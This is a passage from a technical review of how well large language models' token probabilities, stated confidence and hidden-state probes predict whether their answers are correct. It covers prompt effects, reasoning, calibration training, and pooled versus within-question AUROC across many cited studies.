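The stated probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.702 throughout. A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better than the token score does, but would reach the opposite conclusion about the same answers with the original prompt. The token score's AUROC was higher with the original prompt in all 20 settings. Changing the prompt changed which signal was better in 13 settings, and in 8 of those the confidence intervals supported both conclusions.

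Changing the context moved the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between the signals by 0.287 on average, about as much as the original gap of 0.304, and in no consistent direction. The token score was below the model's accuracy in 18 settings after the bare question, and above it in all 20 in the original prompt. The better-calibrated context was therefore mostly the one where the token score happened to be closer to the accuracy.

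Most of the shift came from the instruction to answer briefly. Along one path of edits, also asking for a probability changed the AUROC by only 0.002, though it did change the level of the scores. A likely reason is the paraphrase problem. After a bare question, the model may be about to write a full sentence, so the probability of starting with "Astana" reflects its style as much as its knowledge. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. When both prompts asked for a single option letter and one also asked for a probability, the AUROC changed by 0.043 on average, and which signal was better never changed.

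A token score should therefore come from the prompt that produced the answer, at least when a model scores its own work. A threshold chosen in a context where the average score is 0.15 is useless in one where it is 0.73. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. In base models, which have had no instruction training, it was smaller and had no consistent direction. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or let any model reason before answering.

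Stated confidence only weakly reflected correctness when Kim and Kang replaced the model's guess with an answer they supplied and had it write only the probability. Models gave a correct answer a probability only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same number. The form of the answer made a larger difference. On trivia questions, the reference form of a correct answer received a probability 0.114 higher than an equally correct listed alias. Models also rated their own wrong answers 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answers.

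### Where the stated number forms

Results like these could mean that a model makes up a number when asked for one. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied where the number comes from in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 62 layers. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a newline and then a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, ending in a colon. The model then named a class without any reasoning.

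If the model assesses the answer only on request, the work should happen at that final colon. If it assesses the answer as it reads it, the result should already be in the hidden state at the newline, which comes before the request and can't draw on it. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by changing hidden states and watching the stated confidence:

- They subtracted the average hidden state of 25 low-confidence answers from that of 25 high-confidence ones, using only correct answers for both groups. Adding this difference at the newline raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25, while the same change at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. It did nothing at the token just after the newline.
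- They replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the newline, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24% of the loss.
- They moved the newline's hidden state from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer on the page were the same as before.
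- They used a shorter prompt with a 0–9 scale and stopped the final colon from attending to the newline. This changed about 21% of the replies, against 10% for a control token. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer did no more than the control.

The model therefore forms the assessment before the request and retrieves it later. The assessment also travels by routes other than the newline. Restoring the newline recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, and cutting the direct link had no effect with the longer ten-class prompt. Kumaran and colleagues think that with this prompt, the information travels through the hundred or so tokens in between.

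They also tested whether stated confidence is just token probability put into words. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the mean, the minimum and the first token's, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the newline's hidden state explained a further 38%. Altering the hidden state that had produced the answer's first token left stated confidence unchanged. Stated confidence therefore draws on something beyond those summaries, but it predicted correctness less well than the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. It was also unstable, as ratings of the same answers under two arrangements of the prompt correlated at only 0.63.

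### What reasoning does to token probability

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. If that reasoning ends with "so the capital must be Almaty", the model will assign "Almaty" a probability near 1 in the final answer, whether or not it is correct. That probability measures whether the answer matches the reasoning.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven models for an answer letter either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen letter for every model, and raised it more when the letter was wrong. On questions where the model chose the same letter both ways, so that changed answers could not affect the result, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

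Welch and colleagues found that ranking also gets worse. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images, on visual maths problems. The measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

| Score | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
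| P(True) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rose from 64% to 80% across the columns, while sequence probability stopped being useful. The loss was smaller on a set of exam questions shown as images, where sequence probability still scored 0.36 for the version trained to reason, down from 0.45. Sampling agreement remains useful because the model reasons anew for each sample and can reach a different conclusion.

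To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 visual questions where the reasoning mentioned the final answer, masked every mention, and recomputed that answer's probability. The ratio for sequence probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length was not the cause. The test was less conclusive on the maths problems, because random masking also had a substantial effect there.

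An experimenter can also read the probabilities of the tokens in the reasoning, rather than those in the answer. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes a method that uses these probabilities to filter reasoning chains, with reported gains on competition maths. It also cites findings that reasoning models' shorter chains are more often correct. Anyone using such a score should therefore check that it predicts correctness better than the number of tokens does.

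### What reasoning does to stated confidence

Stated confidence is often better calibrated in reasoning models. Yoon and colleagues compared six of these models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets, and the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia, the reasoning version of GLM-4-32B had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, against 0.084 and 0.675 for the non-reasoning version, with nearly the same accuracy. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and worsened when Yoon and colleagues removed steps such as exploring alternatives.

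In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) controlled how long a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model reasoned by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens or adding "Wait" to make it continue. On 270 questions, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 with no reasoning and up to 0.88 with the longest reasoning. On factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 with about 200 tokens of reasoning, although accuracy barely changed. A second model that saw only the reasoning could reconstruct similar confidence levels.

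Podolak and Verma's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to discover its uncertainty by writing out alternatives. A poor stated number shows that the model reported badly, and the second model's success shows that the reasoning is enough to estimate confidence, but the model could still have other information about its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found usable confidence in hidden states without any reasoning. When they repeated their tests on Magistral Small, a reasoning model, they could still shift its confidence through the newline after the answer. But removing the newline's information no longer mattered, probably because the same information had built up across the reasoning.

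*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that stated confidence becomes inflated as the reasoning budget grows. Its budgets were set by prompt instructions, such as a request for two or three sentences of reasoning, so they may not produce the backtracking that Yoon and colleagues found useful. It also matters when the model is asked for its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence stated before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence stated afterwards as an estimate of whether this particular answer is right.

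Reasoning models still crowd the top of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled replies to maths problems from three of them, and under 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5. They then trained one, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

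$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

For a given answer, the best stated confidence $c$ is the true chance that the answer is correct. During training, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training reinforcing only the confidence values the model outputs, in proportion to how often it outputs them. A model that almost never outputs 0.3 gets almost no chance to learn when 0.3 would be right. The trained model's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard maths set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) shows that on programming tasks, too, right and wrong answers share a few confidence values even after calibration training.

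This crowding results from training, but further training can reduce it. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale, then applied reinforcement learning. Calibration and ranking both improved with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after its own calibration training, the model gave low confidence on most of its remaining errors. The changes appeared mainly in the late layers, which suggests that the model already had the signal and learned to report it better.

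## Which signal is most accurate on the kind of task the probe was trained on?

On questions like those in its training set, a correctness probe usually ranks a model's answers by likelihood of being correct better than the model's stated confidence does. Output probabilities come closer to the probe, and in some tests a classifier trained on them with the same labels matches or beats it. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from using labelled answers to train a classifier on one signal but not on the others.

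### The early case for probes

In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compared five methods of estimating a model's confidence, using eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families with 7 to 47 billion parameters. In one task, the methods had to separate true statements built from Wikipedia facts from copies with one item swapped. In the other, they had to predict from a question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. The probe was a small neural network on the hidden states of layer 24, trained on 54,000 statements for the first task and 11,000 questions for the second.

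The metric was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of true items among those a method flags, averaged over all thresholds. A random score gets the base rate, which was 0.5 for the statements but only 0.11 to 0.27 for the questions, because the models rarely answered them correctly.

On the statements, the probe beat the average token log-probability by 0.3 on average. It also beat every other method by at least 0.1, except for the stated confidence of Mistral 7B Instruct, which scored close to the probe. On the questions, the probe again scored highest, and most other methods were near or below chance.

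The question task also put output probabilities at a disadvantage because no answer existed yet. Mahaut and colleagues instead used the average log-probability of the question's own tokens. That measures how unusual the question's wording is, so the result is little guide to how well an answer's probability would have performed. They also acknowledged that training gave the probe a clear advantage over methods that used no labels, and expected the probe's lead to shrink as models got better at following instructions.

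### Five open models, before and after answering

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested five newer open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem before trying to solve it, then answered and estimated the chance that its answer was right. Kale trained a logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the last token of each confidence request, just before the model wrote its number. The design therefore compares two ways of reading the model's confidence from the same text, although only the probe learned from labelled answers.

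The nine question sets covered factual recall, logic and maths. Kale used 60% of each sample for training, using a tenth of that portion to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining 40%. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Domain | Stated, before answering | Stated, after | Probe, before | Distilled probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
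| Logic | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Maths | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

In every domain, the ordinary probe scored higher before the model answered than stated confidence did afterwards, although in maths the difference was about 0.01. Calibration differed more. After the model answered, the probes' expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than that of stated confidence by 0.17 for factual recall, 0.18 for logic and 0.06 for maths.

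The distilled probe reads the hidden state from before the answer, but learns from the probe that reads the one after it. If $t_i$ is the later probe's estimate for question $i$ and $\hat{c}_i$ is the distilled probe's, training minimises

$$\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2$$

A likely reason this helps is that a single correctness label is a noisier target than the later probe's graded estimate. Going by the averages in the table, distillation closed 58% of the AUROC gap between the two ordinary probes for factual recall, 72% for logic and 53% for maths. (Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, which don't follow from the averaged scores. They may be averages of each model's own percentage.)

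Kale also reports that distillation beat an ordinary early probe with only 25 training examples. But the later probe that supplied those 25 targets was trained on the full training set, so the distilled probe benefited indirectly from far more labels than the ordinary one. The result shows that an early probe can learn to imitate a good later probe from few examples, but building the whole system would take more than 25 labelled answers.

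### Reasoning models, and a number that can be trained

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found a larger calibration gap between stated confidence and a probe in two reasoning models. They trained a linear probe on 10,000 trivia questions, using the hidden state between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer, and tested it on ten answers to each of 1,000 new trivia questions. For Qwen3-14B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.178 for stated confidence and 0.015 for the probe. For Ministral 3 8B, the ECE was 0.247 for stated confidence and 0.023 for the probe, and the Brier scores were 0.263 and 0.105. When the answers to all the questions were pooled, the probe also ranked them by correctness better than stated confidence did, mostly because it separated questions the model could answer from questions it could not.

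They then tested whether training could close that calibration gap. They took reasoning that Qwen3-14B had written, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the result. On trivia, the new model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.178 originally and 0.015 for the probe. The original calibration error therefore came from what the model had learned to write, not from a limit on what a written number can convey.

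### An audit of three signals on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, a probe and sampling agreement, after fixing their hypotheses and pass rules in advance. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including a base and an instruction-trained version of the largest. The questions came from six groups: facts about popular subjects, facts about obscure subjects, difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, grade-school maths, easier competition maths and harder competition maths. Each model answered 500 questions from each group, which gave 30 pairings of model and group.

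Stated confidence was collected in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass. If the formats measured the same underlying confidence, they should have ranked the questions similarly, and the protocol required a rank correlation of at least 0.60. The correlation was 0.126 between the number and the label, −0.069 between the number and the decision, and 0.247 between the label and the decision.

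The numbers were nearly all high, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or above. The decision to pass came with a scoring rule: a correct answer gained one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering pays when

$$p - 2(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A model that is 90% confident should therefore always answer, but the models declined to answer 26.8% of the questions for which they stated a confidence of 90% or more.

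The 842 test questions with all three signals came from ten of the 30 pairings. Always predicting 28%, the models' accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.202.

| Signal | Brier score | Improvement on the constant | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.171 | 15% | 0.032 |
| Probe | 0.152 | 25% | 0.052 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.147 | 28% | 0.064 |

These scores make all three signals look better than they are. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each signal separately within each pairing, which pulls its values towards that pairing's accuracy. Even a useless signal would then give higher scores to easy groups of questions than to hard ones, and so would show some resolution. The size of this effect can be seen in the correlation between stated confidence and the probe, which rose from 0.086 for the raw scores to 0.83 after calibration. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of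 the rise to differences in difficulty between pairings.

The probe scored just below sampling agreement, but this small gap is also less informative than it looks, because the probe was trained to predict, before the model wrote anything, how much its samples would disagree. A probe trained on correctness might have done better or worse.

The audit also measured how early in the network probes could predict whether an answer would be correct. On average, probes passed an AUROC of 0.65 at 7% of the model's depth for factual questions and at 28% for maths. The planned test of this difference was borderline (p = 0.052). After seeing that result, Ghosh and colleagues designed a finer search, which gave a clearer one (p = 0.004). For most of the factual groups, a classifier given only the words of the question did as well as these early probes.

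### Asking the model fifty more questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, trained a classifier without using hidden states. After the model answered, they put about 50 yes-or-no questions to it, such as whether it thought its answer was correct or whether it could explain it. If $x$ is the original question, $a$ the answer and $q_j$ a follow-up question, the feature is

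$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

counting only the probability on "yes" and "no". A linear classifier then learned from labelled answers how to weight these features, along with the model's confidence before and after answering and, on closed-ended tasks, the probabilities of the answer options. The table compares its AUROC for Llama 3 70B with that of a linear classifier on the hidden state at the last token, and with a single confidence question asked after the answer.

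| Task | Hidden state | One confidence question | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open-ended facts) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD (open-ended reading) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
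| DHate (hate speech) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The follow-up questions did far better than the hidden state on the open-ended tasks but far worse on hate speech. On CommonsenseQA, the hidden state did clearly better for the smaller versions of the model, scoring 0.84 at 3 billion parameters, compared with 0.72 for the follow-up questions.

The open-ended results look odd, because the model computes its "yes" and "no" probabilities from hidden states. Let $h$ be the final hidden state at the end of a follow-up question, after the model's last normalisation step, and let $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ be the rows of the output matrix for the two replies. Then, by the softmax formula,

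$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})^\top h}}$$

P(True) has the same formula as a linear probe trained by logistic regression, except that its weights come from the model's output matrix rather than from labelled answers. The fifty follow-up questions amount to fifty readings from such a probe, each taken at the end of a different text.

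So the result means that the hidden state at the end of a well-chosen question is more useful for predicting correctness than the one Sam and colleagues gave their probe. It can't mean that the replies contain information that no hidden state has. Even one confidence question beat that probe on both open-ended tasks, which suggests that the probe was a weak baseline. Orgad and colleagues had found gains of up to 0.18 only by moving a probe to the token where the answer ends.

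Replies can also help predict correctness when they aren't self-assessments. When Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated text, the probability of "yes" was still predictive, though generally less so.

The method's lead over other output signals was also smaller for closed models. On Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, slightly below the best sampling-based scores of 0.71 and 0.70. It did better on tasks with long answers. For GPT-4o mini, its AUROC was 0.73 on grade-school maths and 0.79 on programming, compared with 0.55 and 0.56 for semantic entropy.

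### What happens when output probabilities get labels too

When a signal is a single score, such as a stated percentage, labels can only help by correcting its scale. Platt scaling does this, which lowers the ECE but not the number of ranking mistakes. A large ECE gap between a trained probe and a raw percentage is therefore weak evidence that the probe uses better information. An AUROC gap is stronger evidence because AUROC measures ranking.

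By that standard, the probes in Kale's study had a real but modest lead of 0.07 to 0.15 over stated confidence after the model had answered. Output probabilities also outperformed stated confidence in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). Across models and two question sets, answer log-probability had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for numeric stated confidence.

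With several output features, labels can also change the ranking, because a classifier can learn which features matter. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tested this on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. From these predictions they computed features such as the entropy and the rank of the token the model actually chose. They then trained some random forests (collections of decision trees) on the features from all layers, and others on the raw hidden state at the answer's first token.

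| Input to the classifier | AUROC range, trivia | AUROC range, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens features | 0.75–0.85 | 0.71–0.94 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.62–0.77 | 0.58–0.74 |
| Stated confidence, after answering | 0.51–0.78 | 0.50–0.63 |

The logit-lens features had a higher AUROC than the hidden state in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the reason may be the choice of classifier, since a decision tree splits on one number at a time, while a linear probe can combine thousands of them. The logit-lens features also covered more layers and token positions. The study shows that simple summaries of a model's predictions can carry a strong signal, but it doesn't show that they beat a well-built linear probe.

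Most logit-lens features are not strictly output probabilities, because computing them requires reading the inner layers. Liu and colleagues found that the entropy and cross-entropy of the final layer, which are true output features, were the most important inputs for every model on trivia. Yet classifiers trained on the inner layers alone beat classifiers trained on the final layer alone. Since both sets of classifiers were trained with labels, this suggests that some useful information about correctness was easier to find before the last layer.

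Output probabilities sometimes do well without such help. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared signals on programming problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the log-probability had an AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.677 for the probe. For DiffuCoder, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, the probe did better, but the comparison covered only 19 problems.

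### Why the rankings change from study to study

A model's accuracy on the test questions can decide how bad its stated confidence looks. Xi and colleagues measured the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B on four sets of factual questions:

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 |

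If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was roughly its accuracy plus the ECE. That average fell only from about 91% on TriviaQA to 73% on SimpleQA, while accuracy fell by 66 points. A study would therefore report a moderate calibration problem if it used only TriviaQA and a severe one if it used only SimpleQA. Kale avoided such extremes by sampling questions so that neither correct nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total, but the resulting ECE measures calibration on an artificial mix of questions.

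A probe's accuracy also depends on the type of task. On the hate-speech task, a probe can predict whether the model's answer is correct by working out the right label. If a model labeled every message harmless, for example, its mistakes would be exactly the hateful messages, and a probe that detected hate speech would predict them perfectly. This may be why a probe on the hidden state of Llama 3 70B reached an AUROC of 1.00 on that task. The same method doesn't work for open-ended factual questions, because a linear probe can't produce an answer such as the name of an obscure politician.

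Answer length affects output probabilities most. In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer is one token, and the logit-lens features of Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.94. For a page of maths or code, a single next-token distribution covers little of the answer. Sam and colleagues found that classifiers trained on such a distribution had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60 for the two GPT models on maths and programming.

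Stated confidence can perform especially poorly in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence in over 90% of their replies. Probes had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions, where stated confidence was near chance. Output entropy also did much better than stated confidence, so the probes' lead over stated confidence is little evidence that they beat output probabilities. The prompt matters too, since Kim and Kang reversed the ranking of token probability and stated confidence by changing the text before an answer.

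### Does a combination beat the best single signal?

The gain from combining two scores depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each has an AUROC of $A$, both follow normal distributions with the same spread for correct and wrong answers, and their correlation among answers with the same label is $\rho$. The best weighted sum then has

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{both}} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(A)\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}\right)$$

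where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent scores with an AUROC of 0.75 would reach 0.83 together. With a correlation of 0.8, they would reach only 0.76.

The follow-up questions are the best example of a gain. On SQuAD, using five to ten of them gave an AUROC of about 0.90 for Llama 3 8B, and using the full set gave 0.95. Each extra question helped less than the one before, as expected with overlapping features.

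*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* added 202 surface features to a baseline that already contained the correctness of the model's first answer, its token log-probability and its stated confidence. The features did not improve predictions of whether the second answer would be correct. Kirin tested how much hidden states add to answer length, token confidence and question difficulty. Early in the model's reasoning, they added little when answers to different questions were pooled, but they still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question.

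*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to combine human and model answers on 3,957 judgement tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Human raters and the model Sonnet made fairly different mistakes, so always trusting the right one would have given 78% accuracy, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. But combining sources that make different mistakes helps only if their scores also show which source is wrong. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than the better single source. Fitting a logistic regression to human and model confidence did not consistently beat taking the more confident answer.

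### How far up the scale does the evidence go?

The largest model probed in these comparisons is Llama 3 70B, from 2024, and the largest newer one is Qwen3-32B. The results show little sign, among the models tested, of the shrinking gap that Mahaut and colleagues expected. In Kale's study, a layer-16 probe applied after the model answered had a higher AUROC than stated confidence. The difference was 0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.07 in Qwen3-32B for factual recall, 0.13 and 0.16 for logic, and 0.07 and 0.05 for maths.

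Stated confidence looks better in some stronger models. Kale also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two closed models from 2026. The confidence they stated after answering had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79 on maths, compared with an average of 0.62 for the open models. On factual questions, the AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.70, compared with an average of 0.66 for the open models. Shi and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini on their own tasks. Even after rescaling, the ECE within individual datasets was 0.14 to 0.18.

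Claude's 0.79 on maths is higher than the probes' average of 0.67 on the open models, but the two figures are for different models' answers, and a probe on Claude might also score higher. Only Anthropic could run that comparison, because Kale could not get hidden states from either closed model.

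## Does a probe recognise a wrong answer or a hard question?

A probe can predict a model's mistakes by detecting something about the particular answer, such as a slip in a calculation, or by recognising a question that the model usually gets wrong. Both raise the AUROC over answers to many different questions, so we can't tell from a high AUROC alone which of the two a probe is doing.

Probes on the last prompt token can only rank questions, because they give every answer to a question the same score. Di Cicco's high AUROC on programming tasks can therefore only come from differences between tasks. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes of this kind on trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did, but they too could only rank questions. It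 remains open whether probes on the model's reasoning or answer recognise wrong answers or just hard questions.

### Counting the pairs

The pooled AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one. Some of these pairs are two answers to the same question, and the rest are answers to different questions. Suppose there are $N_w$ pairs within questions and the score ranks a share $A_w$ of them correctly, counting ties as half. Let $N_b$ and $A_b$ be the same quantities for pairs between questions. The pooled figure is the share of all pairs ranked correctly, so

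$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_w A_w + N_b A_b}{N_w + N_b} = \lambda A_w + (1 - \lambda) A_b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_w}{N_w + N_b}$$

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, draws two conclusions from this formula. First, a score that depends only on the question ties on every within-question pair, so its $A_w$ is exactly 0.5. Second, if the model answers each question only once, there are no within-question pairs, so $\lambda$ is 0 and the pooled AUROC includes no comparison between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

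*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions that a model answers ten times each. The model gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. Suppose a predictor scores each answer using only its question's success rate, 0.9 for the easy question and 0.1 for the hard one. Pairing each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs.

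| Correct answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Hard question | Hard question | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Easy question | Hard question | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **90** |

The predictor has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and a within-question AUROC of 0.50. Here $\lambda$, the share of pairs that compare two answers to the same question, is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as the test set grows. With fifty questions of each type, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs (0.36%) are within questions, and the pooled AUROC is still 0.90.

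On real test sets, the pooled AUROC also depends mostly on comparisons between different questions. Zhou and colleagues tested measures of token-level certainty for five models on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. The best measure was the gap between the logits of the most probable token and the twentieth, averaged over the whole response. It ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 80.1% of pairs from different questions and 58.3% of pairs from the same question. Because 99% of the pairs came from different questions, the pooled AUROC was 0.799. Perfect separation of right and wrong answers to the same question would have raised it by only about 0.004. Scores based on output probabilities therefore need to be tested within questions, as probes do.

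A score can have a high between-question figure without measuring only difficulty, since a perfect detector of wrong answers would rank pairs correctly both between and within questions. The two figures also cover different questions. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong add many easy pairs to the between-question figure and none to the within-question figure. Zhou and colleagues checked this by measuring how well average scores rank questions by the model's accuracy on them, using the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the AUROC. The result fell from 0.740 to 0.666 when they kept only questions with both right and wrong answers, while the within-question AUROC, averaged equally over questions, was 0.615. The remaining difference was not distinguishable from chance for that score, but it was for two of the other three scores they tried.

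Pooling several datasets creates the same problem on a larger scale, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out. A score that is higher on easier datasets gets a higher pooled AUROC, even if it can't rank the answers within any of them. Averaging the AUROCs of the separate datasets removes that effect, but not the effect of differences in difficulty between questions in the same dataset.

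### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut tested how well one can predict whether an answer is correct without looking at it, by scoring each answer with the share of the model's other answers to the same problem that were correct. The test used 192,315 public answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. For 92% of the problems there were only two answers, so each answer's score was 0 or 1. The score still had an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in published work on probing reasoning models. On 64 graduate-level science questions, each answered 256 times by Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was 0.917.

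This score has no practical use, because it requires graded answers to the same question. It also ranks wrong answers above correct answers to the same question. If nine answers in ten are correct, a correct answer has eight correct ones among the other nine, while the wrong answer has nine, so it scores higher. None of the 0.873 can therefore come from detecting individual wrong answers. But the result shows only that difficulty could explain the published figures. Testing whether it does requires an actual probe.

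For that test, Bulut built a probe similar to one from David (2025). David had used one attempt per problem and reported an AUROC of 0.84 from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. Bulut used 128 maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had answered 256 times each, and ran the text through a compressed copy of that model to recover the hidden states. Bulut then trained the probe on some problems and tested it on others. The within-question test used the 22 problems with enough of both right and wrong answers.

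| Tokens of reasoning so far | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

At four tokens, the probe reproduced the published result but could not tell right answers from wrong ones to the same problem. The 95% interval for the within-question figure was 0.466 to 0.527, so any signal was probably too weak, on average, to be useful. The pooled figure also fell as the reasoning went on, though one would expect it to rise if the probe were tracking the progress of an attempt. Bulut suggests that the first few hidden states still carry information about the prompt, and that this information fades as the model writes.

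A probe trained on many problems might miss a within-question signal because differences between problems dominate its training. To check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training. The within-question AUROC was still at chance after four tokens, but reached 0.556 after 32, with an interval of 0.522 to 0.588. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal in three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. In two of those three, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong answers, so they hardly affected the average.

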